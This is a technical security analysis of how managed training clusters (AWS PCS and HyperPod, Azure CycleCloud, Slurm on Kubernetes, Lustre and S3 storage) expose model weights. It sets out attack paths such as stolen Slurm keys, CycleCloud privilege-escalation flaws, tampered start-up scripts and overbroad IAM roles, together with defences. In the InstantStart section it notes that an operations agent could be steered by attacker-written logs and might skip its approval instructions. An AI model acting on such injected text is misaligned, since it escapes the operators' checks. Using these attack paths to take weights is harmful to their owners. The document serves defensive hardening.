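In AWS Parallel Computing Service (PCS), AWS runs the Slurm controller, slurmctld, in a service-owned account, while the worker nodes run in the customer's account. The controller manages the nodes through a cross-account network interface inside the customer's private network.

AWS presents this separation as a way to keep resources secure and isolated. It keeps a researcher with root on a worker node from logging in to the controller's machine. It gives the worker nodes much less protection from the controller, because the controller normally sends slurmd the jobs to run. A customer that blocked those instructions would also stop its own training jobs.

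PCS creates the cluster's key and stores it in AWS Secrets Manager, a service for passwords and keys. AWS's template reference has separate fields for the Slurm key and the key that signs REST tokens, which could lead an administrator to treat them as two secrets. However, AWS states in its answers to customers that they are "the same resource serving different purposes". The same parties can therefore read both:

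- **The PCS service.** It creates the key, and AWS says that it configures each machine it launches with the key.
- **Users and programs in the customer's account.** Anyone whose IAM permissions allow them to retrieve this secret can read it.
- **Anyone with root on a worker node or login node.** A copy of a login node's disk may contain the key as well.

SchedMD's instructions for a separate token-signing key put it only on the controller and the accounting server. PCS also lets every worker node sign tokens, but that adds little danger, since the Slurm key on those machines already lets its holder impersonate users. Giving the key to the developer's other software is a larger risk. To let a job-submission website create its own tokens, AWS has the customer fetch the signing key from Secrets Manager and write the username, UID and group IDs into each token. An intruder on that website's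 server would then hold the key that the controller and worker nodes use among themselves. A developer could reduce this risk by having a small, well-guarded program issue the tokens, so the website never receives the key.

The REST interface listens on a private address inside the customer's network, and AWS's example connects to it over plain HTTP, so the developer relies on the network to stop anyone from copying a token in transit.

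Until October 2025, a customer that suspected a theft had to create a new cluster to change the key. On October 22, AWS (2025) announced that customers could replace the key through Secrets Manager. According to AWS, the replacement takes only a few minutes, but the customer must first stop all jobs and reduce every group of worker nodes to zero machines. Customers can schedule replacements, but they have to shut the machines down by hand each time.

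EKS, by comparison, replaces its private signing key every seven days while the cluster keeps running. A developer with a training run on thousands of PCS machines would have to save a checkpoint, shut everything down, change the key and resume. Without reserved capacity, the developer might not get all the machines back. Many developers will presumably put off changing the key until they have strong evidence that it was stolen, which gives an undetected thief more time to use it.

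Because PCS launches new worker nodes after the shutdown, an intruder who had root only on the old ones loses that access along with the key. Login nodes that the customer runs itself are not replaced. AWS requires the customer to install the new key on them by hand, so an intruder who remained on one could read the new key too. Changing the key does not stop an attacker who controls the PCS controller, because the controller receives the new key.

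### Recent flaws in MUNGE and Slurm

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a buffer overflow in the program, in which a message overruns the memory set aside for it (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). An ordinary user with access to a machine running MUNGE could make the program leak key material from its memory, and then forge credentials for any user.

Any researcher who could log in to a training cluster or run a job on it would probably have had enough access to carry out the attack, because it did not require root or any special role. So would an outsider who stole a researcher's password. MITRE (2026), which maintains the CVE catalogue, confirms that the attacker could also impersonate root. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact "total" in an assessment included in MITRE's entry.

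The flaw affected versions 0.5 through 0.5.17, and Dunlap fixed it in 0.5.18. It scored 7.7 on the standard ten-point severity scale. Titouan Lazard of LEXFO, a security company, found it during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that used it. Dunlap advised sites to generate new keys after upgrading, because a key copied before the upgrade would still work.

AWS's instructions for PCS use Slurm's own key file, which suggests that PCS clusters do not depend on MUNGE for authentication. If so, they would avoid this flaw but still share MUNGE's underlying weakness, because a program on every machine needs access to a key that lets its holder impersonate any user.

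In 2025, Slurm's accounting system had a less serious fault, CVE-2025-43904, that could let a coordinator, a user with limited authority over an account's members, promote someone to Slurm administrator. SchedMD fixed it in versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11. An attacker had to start as a coordinator, and a Slurm administrator does not automatically have root on the machines, so reaching the weights through this fault took more steps than through the one in MUNGE.

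Under PCS, AWS can update the controller for every customer. The programs on the worker nodes come from a machine image that the customer chooses, so fixing the whole cluster may also require the customer to act.

### How CycleCloud creates and configures machines

Customers normally run Azure CycleCloud themselves, as a web application on a virtual machine. Microsoft promotes it for both AI and scientific computing. For example, *Azure CycleCloud 8.8 and CCWS 1.2 at SC25 and Ignite* (anhoward, 2025) announced improved health checks for both kinds of work.

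CycleCloud does a different job from slurmctld. It creates the machines on which Slurm runs and sets Slurm up on them, after which slurmctld assigns the jobs. An administrator describes the cluster in a template, and CycleCloud then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It asks Azure to create the virtual machines, using an Azure identity that the customer has given it.
2. If the customer has supplied a start-up configuration, each machine applies it first. Microsoft suggests using this for settings such as disks and networking.
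3. Jetpack, CycleCloud's agent on the machine, downloads a list of the set-up files and carries out the configuration they describe, including the installation of Slurm.
4. CycleCloud continues to manage the machines, and Microsoft has added actions for restarting or reimaging some of them.

The set-up scripts normally run as root, so anyone with permission to change a cluster's configuration may be able to gain root access to its machines. Customers also depend on CycleCloud for the version of Slurm it installs. Microsoft says in its release notes that it corrected an older Slurm component with a known security flaw.

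CycleCloud's Azure identity gives an attacker another route to the weights. Customers often assign it Azure's Contributor role over a whole subscription, which lets it create, change and delete most resources there and retrieve the access keys of storage accounts. If the developer kept checkpoints in the same subscription and had not disabled those keys, an attacker who took over the CycleCloud server could read the checkpoints without accessing a worker node.

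The customer can give CycleCloud a narrower role, keep checkpoints in a separate subscription and turn off key-based access to storage. CycleCloud still needs permission to create and configure machines, so these measures protect stored checkpoints better than the weights in a running job.

A Microsoft update that fixed a 2021 flaw also restricted one of CycleCloud's built-in service accounts, which, according to Microsoft, "had more permissions than were necessary".

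### CycleCloud's vulnerabilities

Microsoft disclosed four serious CycleCloud flaws in 2024, each of which let someone with an ordinary account gain much greater privileges. *Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) states that an attacker with the User role could use the first, CVE-2024-29993, disclosed in April, to obtain the SuperUser role. In July, Microsoft published an advisory with the same title for CVE-2024-38092, which let an attacker with the User role obtain the Administrator role.

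The two later flaws could give an attacker direct access to the machines. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2024-43469 Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a user with basic permissions could change a cluster's configuration, gain root, and run commands on any cluster in the same CycleCloud instance. In some cases the attacker could also obtain administrators' credentials. Microsoft's *Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024) describes CVE-2024-43602 in the same words.

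Microsoft scored CVE-2024-43469 at 8.8 in September and CVE-2024-43602 at 9.9 in November. The scores differ because of a single entry in the scoring formula, which records whether the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable software's own sphere of authority. Microsoft judged that this was possible only for the November flaw. Since the described consequences are identical, the gap in scores is not a good reason to think the September flaw was much safer. In its advisories, Microsoft lists different underlying faults, code injection and improper authorization, but does not explain how the two are related.

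Researchers found another group of five vulnerabilities in 2026. The security company STAR Labs lists three of them in *CVE-2026-57969* (2026), *CVE-2026-58279* (2026) and *CVE-2026-77909* (2026). Microsoft lists the other two in *CVE-2026-70340 Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-65806 Azure CycleCloud Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Access the attacker needed | What it gave | Fixed in |
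|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-29993 | April 2024 | 8.8 | User role | SuperUser role in CycleCloud | 8.6.1 |
| CVE-2024-38092 | July 2024 | "Important" | User role | Administrator role in CycleCloud | 8.6.2 |
| CVE-2024-43469 | September 2024 | 8.8 | Basic user permissions | Root on any cluster in the instance | 8.6.4 |
| CVE-2024-43602 | November 2024 | 9.9 | Basic user permissions | Root on any cluster in the instance | 8.6.5 |
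| CVE-2026-57969 | July 2026 | 8.8 | Low-privilege account | Higher privileges | 8.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-58279 | July 2026 | 6.5 | Low-privilege account | Higher privileges, with power to make unauthorized changes | 8.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-70340 | August 2026 | 8.1 | Cluster Creator role | Ownership of another user's cluster | 8.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-65806 | August 2026 | 6.5 | Low-privilege account | Credentials | 8.9.2 |
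| CVE-2026-77909 | September 2026 | 7.7 | Low-privilege account | Credentials | Unclear |

For CVE-2026-77909, STAR Labs lists 8.9.2 as the affected product. In its other recent advisories, Microsoft names the product by its fixed version, so 8.9.2 may contain the fix. A customer should check the release notes before assuming this. NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, confirms that the exposed information includes credentials.

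The advisories report no known attacks using any of these flaws. That is mildly reassuring, but Microsoft has not revised the 2024 entries since the day it published them, so they reflect only what it knew then.

CVE-2026-70340 shows why severity scores are a poor guide to the risk of weight theft. An attacker with the Cluster Creator role could overwrite and take over another user's cluster, even an administrator's. Microsoft's advisory rates the effect on confidentiality as "none", but also states that the attacker could run code with the access available within that cluster. If that access included the checkpoint storage, the attacker could presumably read the weights.

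Several of these flaws also broke the separation between users or clusters in one CycleCloud instance. A developer might use one server to manage separate clusters for its pretraining team and for outside contractors. A contractor could then have used either of the late 2024 flaws to reach the pretraining cluster. A separate CycleCloud instance for the most valuable run, with its own Azure identity, would have prevented that.

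In *Announcing Azure CycleCloud Workspace for Slurm*, xpillons (2026) announced single sign-on through Entra ID for Microsoft's packaged version of CycleCloud with Slurm. This can make it harder for an outsider to steal an account, but it does not stop a legitimate user from exploiting a fault in CycleCloud's account permissions.

Microsoft credits researchers from one company, XBreach.ai, with finding all five of the 2026 flaws, so the disclosures may reflect one team's close attention more than a sudden decline in the software. The disclosures also do not show that CycleCloud is less secure than a controller the provider hosts. Microsoft has to tell customers about CycleCloud flaws because they must install the updates themselves, whereas a provider that fixes its own hosted service may not need to announce anything.

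Breaking into one company's CycleCloud server does not give an attacker access to any other company's, but each company has to patch its own. Customers on version 7.9, which Microsoft retired in September 2023, had to migrate to version 8 to get the July 2024 fix.

### Slurm on top of managed Kubernetes

Some specialized GPU clouds run Slurm inside Kubernetes. CoreWeave calls its version SUNK, Nebius calls its version Soperator, and SchedMD develops a toolset called Slinky. Researchers keep the Slurm commands they know, and the provider can use Kubernetes to start, monitor and replace the parts of the Slurm cluster.

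In a typical design, slurmctld runs in one pod, and each worker node has a pod that runs slurmd. When a researcher submits a job, slurmctld sends it to slurmd as usual, and the training program runs inside slurmd's pod. Kubernetes normally stores the Slurm key as a secret and mounts it in the pods that need it.

The job's security now depends on both Kubernetes and Slurm. An attacker who controls the Kubernetes API server can read the Slurm key, replace slurmctld or run commands directly in the training pods. Even an attacker who can only read secrets in Slurm's namespace may be able to impersonate every Slurm user. The excessive kubelet permission that Helton reported would be dangerous here too, because an attacker who ran commands in a slurmd pod could read the weights and the Slurm key.

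An attacker who compromises Slurm can run jobs in the slurmd pods, but whether they can also take over the worker nodes or Kubernetes depends on how the provider configured those pods. The pods often have elevated privileges because slurmd has to switch between users and divide up processors and accelerators. With enough privileges, an attacker who has root in the pod can gain root on the worker node. If the pod also has a service account with broad permissions, the attacker may be able to change the Kubernetes cluster. A provider can limit both dangers by removing unneeded privileges and giving the pods no Kubernetes credentials.

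Kubernetes' controls also apply less precisely to Slurm jobs. Admission control checks the slurmd pod when Kubernetes creates it, but where that pod keeps running between jobs, it does not check the scripts researchers submit later. The Kubernetes audit log also does not show which researcher started a job. An investigator needs Slurm's records for that, and an attacker who controls slurmctld can falsify them.

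Similarly, namespaces don't separate two teams that submit jobs to the same slurmd pods, which leaves only Slurm's rules and Linux file permissions to keep them apart. A developer that wants a firmer boundary needs separate Slurm clusters with different keys. If both clusters run under one Kubernetes control plane, an attacker who takes over that control plane can still get both keys.

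## How HyperPod sets up, repairs and reaches its machines

A scheduler can only use machines that already run its agent, so another part of the managed layer has to create the machines, install the agent (the kubelet or slurmd), and replace machines that fail. In Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, this part can put software on a worker node without submitting a job to Kubernetes or Slurm, so Kubernetes' admission policies and Slurm's job records do not cover what it does. An attacker who controlled it could reach the weights without touching the API server or slurmctld.

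### Whose account the machines run in

HyperPod's worker nodes run in a virtual private cloud (VPC, a private network inside AWS) that AWS manages and that "doesn't appear in the customer account", according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Amazon EKS support in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, a repost of an AWS article. AWS allocates on-demand machines for HyperPod from a pool of capacity belonging to SageMaker AI, its machine-learning service. Ordinary virtual machines rented from AWS appear in the customer's own account, and Parallel Computing Service also keeps its worker nodes there.

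The customer has its own VPC, which holds resources such as a shared file system. Cross-account network interfaces join the two networks. Each interface works like a network card for a machine in one party's account but has an address in the other party's network. The nodes use these interfaces to reach the EKS control plane and the customer's container registry and logging service.

Customers create the EKS cluster first and then attach HyperPod machines to it, as AWS's *Getting started with Amazon EKS support in SageMaker HyperPod* instructs. AWS pairs each HyperPod cluster with a single EKS cluster, so a developer that wants two training runs under separate API servers has to build two HyperPod clusters.

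Customers using Slurm can create a cluster without supplying their own VPC. According to AWS's *Prerequisites for using SageMaker HyperPod*, the machines then go into AWS's "platform VPC", where the customer presumably cannot set its own network rules. Customers have to choose before creating the cluster, because they cannot change its network settings afterwards.

Even in its own VPC, a developer cannot use AWS's firewall rules to separate the machines of one training job from each other, because the fast network between accelerators requires the machines in a group to accept all traffic from one another. An intruder on one machine would have a network path to the rest. In AWS Labs' *Additional Information*, which accompanies a sample HyperPod set-up, the same group of rules also covers traffic from EKS and to the file system.

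It is also unclear how much of a node's traffic passes through the customer's network. HyperPod writes a file on each machine that lists the cluster's nodes, and AWS's *Base lifecycle scripts provided by HyperPod* shows a sample in which each node has an "AgentIpAddress" and a "CustomerIpAddress". The names suggest that AWS's agent may have its own network connection, which the customer's firewall rules and traffic records would not cover. A developer that relies on blocking outbound traffic should ask AWS what the agent can still send.

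Because the machines are in AWS's account rather than the customer's, a thief with stolen customer credentials probably cannot copy a node's disk with ordinary AWS commands, but this protection does not restrict AWS's own systems.

### Preparing a new machine

People on both sides can alter what happens during a node's life, as the table shows.

| Step | Who could tamper with it on the customer's side | Who could tamper with it on AWS's side | What a malicious change would reach |
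|---|---|---|---|
| Machine image | Whoever builds the customer's image, if it supplies one | Whoever builds AWS's image | Every machine that starts from the image |
| Start-up scripts | Anyone who can write to the storage bucket that holds them | Whoever controls the HyperPod service that runs them | Root on each new machine |
| Health monitoring | On EKS, anyone who can edit the agent's namespace | Whoever publishes the agent | Probably every machine with accelerators |
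| Replacement | Administrators who can add and delete nodes | Whoever controls the HyperPod service | Running jobs, which it can interrupt, and new machines |
| Job resumption | Whoever builds the training container or can edit the recovery software | Whoever publishes the recovery software | Weights and code in the training container |
| Software update | Administrators who can start an update | Whoever supplies the new software | Every updated machine |

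A node starts from a machine image, a copy of a disk with the operating system and other software installed. By default, HyperPod uses an image that AWS builds. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod enhances ML infrastructure with scalability and customizability*, another repost from AWS, customers that use EKS can now supply their own. A developer that does so can inspect the software before any node runs it, but must also secure the system that builds the image and keep the image up to date.

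The machine next downloads start-up scripts, which AWS calls lifecycle scripts, from the customer's S3 bucket and runs them. AWS's sample scripts for Slurm create users, install packages, mount the shared file system and start Slurm. In practice the scripts need root privileges, which these tasks normally require. Machines added later run the scripts too. AWS's *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* indicates that the scripts also run during software updates.

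An attacker who can write to the script bucket can therefore run code on the cluster without having access to it. They can change a script and wait for a machine to fail. HyperPod then starts a replacement, which runs the changed script as root. Once the training job resumes, the attacker's code can read the weights on that machine. On a Slurm cluster, the code could also read the shared key and use it to pose as any user on the other machines.

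For this reason the script bucket needs as much protection as the checkpoints, though a developer could easily mistake it for routine configuration. AWS Labs' sample takes its scripts from the top level of a general-purpose bucket. If a developer also let training jobs write their output there, one hijacked job could rewrite the scripts for every later machine. Keeping the scripts in a separate bucket that the nodes can read but not change would prevent this, and the developer could then allow only a reviewed release process to update the scripts.

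The scripts' logs are less useful against an attacker. HyperPod uploads the set-up log to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod cluster management*. But the scripts write that log themselves, so a malicious script can leave out what it did.

Slurm customers have been able to do without these scripts since May 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI-based node lifecycle configuration for Slurm clusters* (2026) announced an image that contains the required software and configuration, and in July AWS extended the option to clusters that add machines as capacity becomes available. An attacker can then no longer get in through the script bucket, unless the customer adds the optional extension script, which HyperPod also fetches from S3. Without that script, the developer relies on AWS's image for the whole set-up. This is probably worthwhile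 for a small team, because AWS has more people to secure an image than the team has to secure its scripts.

AWS has a separate permission for software updates, UpdateClusterSoftware, which it includes in its sample policies for administrators. A thief with an administrator's credential could start an update but could not change the contents of AWS's image. If the thief had also altered the start-up scripts, the update would run them, so the thief would not have to wait for a hardware failure.

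### Finding and replacing faulty machines

Before a machine accepts work, HyperPod runs basic health checks and, if the customer turns them on, deeper tests that put the accelerators and network under load. A monitoring agent runs continuously on every machine with accelerators. According to AWS Labs, it looks for problems such as failed GPUs, crashed drivers and a deadlocked operating system kernel. On EKS, the agent runs as a pod. AWS extended it to Slurm clusters in 2025 (*Amazon SageMaker HyperPod announces health monitoring agent support for Slurm clusters*, 2025).

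To detect crashed drivers and kernel faults, the agent probably needs more access to the machine than an ordinary pod has. With that access, a malicious version could read the weights in memory on thousands of machines at once.

A false health report would do less damage. When the agent marks a machine as unhealthy, HyperPod reboots or replaces it, so an attacker who could forge reports could disrupt training but not see the weights. But an attacker who had also changed the start-up scripts could use false reports to choose when HyperPod ran them and on how many machines. HyperPod's continuous provisioning mode makes this easier because it keeps trying to add missing machines "without requiring any manual intervention" (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports continuous provisioning for enhanced cluster operations*, 2025).

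On EKS, HyperPod uses a service-linked role to replace nodes and restart jobs. This role is an identity in the customer's account that AWS reserves for the service. According to AWS's *AmazonSageMakerHyperPodServiceRolePolicy*, customers cannot attach the role's policy to their own users or roles. A thief with a stolen password therefore cannot give the policy to another identity. AWS writes the policy, so customers cannot narrow it.

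In its guide to HyperPod permissions, AWS confuses this role with the one the nodes use. It tells customers to attach the same policy to the nodes' role, but according to the policy's own page, they cannot. Classmethod's *EKS オーケストレータを使った最低限の HyperPod クラスターを作成してみる*, a Japanese guide to building a minimal HyperPod cluster, uses AmazonSageMakerClusterInstanceRolePolicy for the nodes instead. Administrators need to distinguish the two roles because they can restrict the nodes' role but not the service's.

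Customers can turn off automatic recovery, but accelerators then sit idle after a fault until an engineer replaces the faulty machine. Turning it off would prevent unwanted replacements by a service that was working properly, though an attacker who controlled the service could ignore the setting.

### Restarting the job

After HyperPod replaces a machine, the training job has to restart from a checkpoint. On EKS, customers can automate this with AWS's HyperPod training operator, a set of programs that run in the Kubernetes cluster. AWS describes three main parts. A job controller creates the pods. Pod managers, each responsible for several hundred pods, watch the training processes. An elastic agent, which the customer installs in its own training container, starts and restarts those processes.

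The elastic agent therefore runs in the same container as the weights and the training code. A malicious version could copy both, or change the code as it started. The customer builds the container, so the customer can choose one version of the agent, inspect it and use it for the whole run. The customer has less control over the job controller, which AWS publishes as an EKS add-on. An attacker who controlled the job controller could use its permission to create pods. Without a strict admission policy, that permission can be enough to gain root access to the worker nodes.

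### Logging in through Systems Manager

Engineers reach individual nodes through AWS Systems Manager, a service for administering machines remotely. An agent on each node connects outward to AWS, so the node does not have to accept logins from the internet. When someone requests a session, AWS checks their IAM permissions and passes the session to the agent.

On HyperPod these sessions start as root. AWS instructs users to switch to an ordinary account called "ubuntu" before running jobs, but the instruction itself doesn't prevent them from staying root. AWS's example opens a root session on a machine in a group named "controller-group".

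AWS's sample policy for researchers lets them open sessions on "all resources". If a developer copied the policy and kept the default login, every researcher, and anyone who stole a researcher's credential, would have root on every node, including the machine that runs slurmctld. AWS advises customers to give users only the permissions they need, but its sample policy does not follow that advice. A better policy would let most researchers open sessions only on a login node.

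Systems Manager also has a setting called Run As, which starts each IAM user's or role's sessions under an ordinary Linux account. An administrator names that Linux account in a tag on the IAM user or role, so the protection depends on who can edit the tags. AWS's sample policy for creating clusters lets its holder tag any role in the AWS account, and the holder could use this to assign themselves another user's Linux account.

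The Linux accounts must also lack root access. AWS's script for adding users to a running Slurm cluster puts each new user in the "docker" group on the head node, which runs the controller. Membership of that group normally amounts to root access. The script also has an option to give the user administrator rights on every node. A developer could turn on Run As, use AWS's script, and still leave its researchers able to read the key that controls the whole Slurm cluster.

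None of these settings would limit an attacker who controlled Systems Manager itself. AWS checks the user's permission before the agent opens the session, so a compromised service could skip the check and open a root session without a customer's credentials. Customers cannot easily remove the connection, because AWS lists communication with Systems Manager as a minimum requirement for HyperPod machines to work properly.

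### Stolen credentials and a compromised service

A customer can revoke a stolen credential, and the thief can do only what the customer's policies allow, though in the worst case that may be everything. AWS's sample policy for creating clusters lets its holder read and write the objects in every S3 bucket in the account, delete the buckets' access policies, and attach new permissions to any role. A thief whose stolen credential carried that policy could download the checkpoints without accessing the cluster. For everyday administration of Slurm clusters, AWS offers a much narrower sample policy without S3 access. A developer should use the broad policy only while it builds the cluster, if at all.

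Someone with root on a node can also use the credentials of the role AWS gives that node. According to Classmethod, the standard policy for that role allows access to S3 buckets whose names begin with "sagemaker-". A developer that put its checkpoints in such a bucket could expose them to every node with that policy, including nodes whose jobs don't need them. On EKS, AWS also tells customers to let the nodes download any container image in the account's registry, which may include other projects' training code. Customers can reduce both risks by giving each group of machines its own role, limited to specific buckets and images.

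An attacker who controlled the HyperPod service would not need to steal these credentials, because the service creates the machines and runs their start-up scripts. In Classmethod's sample configuration, the nodes' role also trusts SageMaker, so SageMaker can request the role's credentials. An attacker who could act as SageMaker could use them to read whatever the role could read, without starting a machine.

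The customer's policies still limit what that role can do. On EKS, each training job can have its own storage role, so the nodes' role does not need access to the checkpoints. Slurm jobs commonly use the nodes' role, which makes it harder to keep checkpoint access separate. In either case, a service that can run code as root on the machine can still reach the weights in a running job's memory.

HyperPod's components belong to several AWS services, and an attacker who broke into one service would not necessarily control the others. For example, an attacker who controlled Systems Manager would gain access to running nodes, but not to the system that builds AWS's machine images.

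HyperPod offers a managed version of Karpenter, a tool that adds machines when jobs are waiting and removes idle ones. AWS runs the controller, so it also controls when machines start. A user who can queue enough jobs can then cause new machines to start and run the start-up scripts. EKS's most managed mode and Google's Autopilot similarly hand more of the work to the provider. A developer comparing these services should find out who chooses the machine image, who can force a replacement, and whether the developer can delay an update to test the new software first.

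### InstantStart and AI agents

In September 2026 AWS described HyperPod InstantStart, an open-source tool that creates and manages HyperPod clusters through a web page or an AI agent. The AWS article, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Run agent-driven Amazon SageMaker HyperPod operations with InstantStart*, gives an example in which a user asks the agent for a new cluster and lets it choose the name. The agent creates the EKS cluster, installs the supporting software, and asks the user for the location, type and number of machines. It then creates the HyperPod cluster and connects the storage.

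InstantStart runs in a container in the customer's account, and the container has access to the customer's AWS and Kubernetes credentials. Its agent has 38 tools for tasks such as creating clusters and managing nodes. These tools send requests through the same program as the web page, so both are subject to the same checks. AWS argues that this is more dependable than letting an agent write its own AWS commands.

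The argument is convincing for mistakes. An early version of InstantStart removed a component it had just installed because a form still contained an old setting, and the developers fixed this for both the web page and the agent at once. But the checks would not stop an intruder in the container, who could take the credentials and call AWS directly. AWS accepts that IAM, Kubernetes authorization, network controls and the program's own validation "remain the actual security boundaries".

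Those credentials have to be powerful. For example, when a user turns on one of HyperPod's checkpointing features, InstantStart creates an IAM role, gives it permissions, and sets it to trust the cluster's tokens. An intruder with the same credentials could probably create another role with permission to read the checkpoints.

AWS's template for InstantStart also leaves the web page's network port open to the public "for convenience". AWS tells customers to restrict the port before they use the tool for real work, and to connect through Systems Manager instead. Shipping the template with the port closed would be safer, because some customers will forget to restrict it.

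InstantStart's shared storage creates another risk. The tool mounts one S3 bucket in both the development environment and the training pods, so a researcher can edit a script and use it in the next job without rebuilding the container. Anyone else who can write to the bucket can also change the next job's code, and a review of the container image would not reveal the change.

AWS says the agent "widens access to the control plane" but not its privileges. That is true of the permissions themselves, but an agent also reads logs and error messages, and an attacker who can write to those may be able to influence what it does. Under InstantStart's diagnostic instructions, the agent is supposed to investigate without changing anything and wait for approval before it acts. A model may not follow those instructions, but IAM will still block any request the agent doesn't have permission to make.

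The same problem arises with ordinary coding assistants. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now offers troubleshooting skills for AI coding assistants* (2026) announced instructions that guide an assistant in collecting evidence from nodes through Systems Manager. If the assistant uses an engineer's normal credential, it may be able to open root sessions on machines that hold the weights. A developer can instead give it a separate identity limited to a fixed set of diagnostic commands.

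## How storage is mounted and what protects the checkpoints

A large training job usually splits the weights and optimizer state among many machines, so an intruder on one worker node may not find the whole model in its memory. But the job saves all the parts to shared storage so that a replacement machine can resume the work. An intruder on one node can therefore often read the complete model from the file system, and an attacker who controls the storage may not need access to any node.

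### The path of a checkpoint

Many developers first write checkpoints to a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Lustre is a widely used example, and AWS, Google and Microsoft sell managed versions. A Lustre metadata server stores the names, owners and permissions of files, while object storage servers store their contents. Each worker node runs Lustre's client software in its operating system. Developers then copy the checkpoints they want to keep to an object store such as S3, which costs less. Programs usually access object stores through web requests.

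The table follows a checkpoint through Amazon FSx for Lustre, AWS's managed version, to S3.

| Stage | What gives access | Where the data is in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory to the node's main memory | The Linux account or container that runs the job | Both memories |
| Main memory to the Lustre servers | The node's network address and the user's numeric ID | The node's memory, and the network if the machine type does not support encryption |
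| Lustre servers to their disks | FSx's permission to use the encryption key | The servers' memory |
| Lustre to S3 | An AWS role reserved for FSx | The memory of the AWS systems that make the copy |
| S3 to a later job or a person | An IAM role that can read the bucket | The reader's memory |

S3 does not enforce the file permissions set in Lustre. According to AWS's *POSIX metadata support for data repositories*, FSx copies each file's owner and permissions to S3 as metadata and restores them if a Lustre file system later imports the file. A researcher without permission to open a checkpoint in Lustre can still download it from S3 if their IAM role lets them read the bucket.

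The customer can have FSx make these copies automatically by linking a Lustre directory to a bucket. FSx normally reaches the bucket through a service-linked role. According to AWS's *Setting up Amazon FSx for Lustre*, if the administrator who creates the file system lacks permission to set up that role but can change the bucket's access policy, FSx adds itself to the policy instead. This gives FSx permission to read, write and delete objects and to rewrite the policy itself, so an attacker who controlled FSx could open the bucket to an outside account. Customers can avoid this by first giving the administrator permission to set up the role.

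### How large a checkpoint is

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, and the developer stores each weight in 2 bytes. The weights take up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB

Training often needs more precision than running the model does. A common method keeps a second, "master" copy of each weight in 4 bytes, and the widely used Adam family of optimizers keeps two running statistics per weight, here also in 4 bytes each. A checkpoint with all of these takes up

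10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

This assumes that the developer saves both copies of the weights and compresses nothing. Some developers would leave out the 2-byte copy, since the training program can recreate it from the master copy, reducing the total to 12 TB. Optimizers that use less precise statistics would reduce it further.

A thief could run or fine-tune the model without the optimizer state, using only the 2 TB of weights, which make up a seventh of the full checkpoint. Rounding each weight to a single byte would shrink them to 1 TB, usually with a small loss of quality. A defender who watches only for transfers the size of a full checkpoint would therefore miss the most serious theft, that of the weights alone.

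### How a machine gets access to the file system

Mounting a file system attaches it to a directory on a machine, so that programs can open its files like any others. On HyperPod clusters with Slurm, the start-up scripts mount the file system.

The scripts need the file system's address and name, but normally no password. AWS's *Lustre root squash* describes two existing controls on FSx: network rules that limit which machines can connect, and file permissions. Customers who use FSx as their main storage must attach the HyperPod cluster to their own private network, so they write the network rules themselves, but those rules have to admit the worker nodes. An attacker who controlled the HyperPod service could add a node under the same rules, mount the file system and copy the checkpoints while the training job continued.

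On Kubernetes, a storage driver does the mounting. Its controller asks the cloud provider to create, change or delete storage, while another part of the driver runs on every worker node, as EKS Workshop, an AWS training course, shows for FSx. A training job gets its storage in four steps:

1. The researcher creates a persistent volume claim, which is a request for storage, in the job's namespace.
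2. The driver's controller creates a file system to meet the request, or Kubernetes matches the claim to storage that an administrator has already defined.
3. Once the scheduler has chosen a machine for the pod, the kubelet there calls the driver, which mounts the file system with root privileges.
4. The kubelet makes the mounted directory available inside the job's container.

As with secrets, any pod in the namespace can normally use the claim, and only the files' Linux permissions limit what it can read or change. The template in AWS's *Terraform Deployment for SageMaker HyperPod* puts the claim for a new file system in the "default" namespace unless the customer chooses another. Kubernetes also puts pods there when users don't specify a namespace, so a developer should move the checkpoints' claim to a namespace that few people can use.

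The driver's credentials are often broader than any single job's. AWS's *Deploy the FSx for Lustre driver* gives the controller a role with the policy AmazonFSxFullAccess, which covers every FSx file system in the account. Someone who stole that role's credentials could delete file systems or turn off their protections. AWS also warns that pods can use the role's permissions unless the customer blocks their access to the instance metadata service, which gives programs on a machine that machine's credentials.

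Another AWS driver, originally for the company's Elastic File System (EFS), can now mount S3 storage as a file system. AWS tells customers to give the part of the driver that runs on each node permission to mount these file systems, write to them and act as root on them. It also tells them to attach AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess, a policy that permits reading every bucket in the account unless another rule denies access. According to AWS re:Post's *How to use a dedicated IAM role with the EFS CSI driver*, this part of the driver uses the worker node's own role by default. Customers who add the permissions to that role would also give them to other programs that can obtain the node's credentials. Recent versions of the driver can use a separate role, and customers can replace the broad S3 policy with one limited to the buckets the job needs.

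Control of mounting also gives an attacker a way to copy disks. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports Amazon EBS CSI driver for persistent storage* (2025) announced a driver for Elastic Block Store (EBS), AWS's virtual disk service. Kubernetes users can snapshot these disks through the driver. An attacker with enough authority in the cluster could make a new disk from the snapshot and mount it in their own pod. If the driver's role was allowed to use the disk's encryption key, AWS would decrypt the data for the attacker just as it does for the training job.

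### How Lustre decides who a user is

When a program opens a file, the Lustre client sends the user's numeric ID (UID) to the metadata server. *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration* (Gouge, 2015) gives the example of a user called jane, with UID 3013, who tries to open a file that belongs to user 3456 and group 4443. Group members may read the file, so the server looks up whether user 3013 is in group 4443.

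The lookup confirms that user 3013 may read the file, but the server relies on the client machine to establish that the request came from jane. Whoever has root on that machine can run a program under any UID. Red Hat's *File Permissions* gives the same warning about NFS, an older and simpler network file system, where root on a client can switch to another user and open that user's files.

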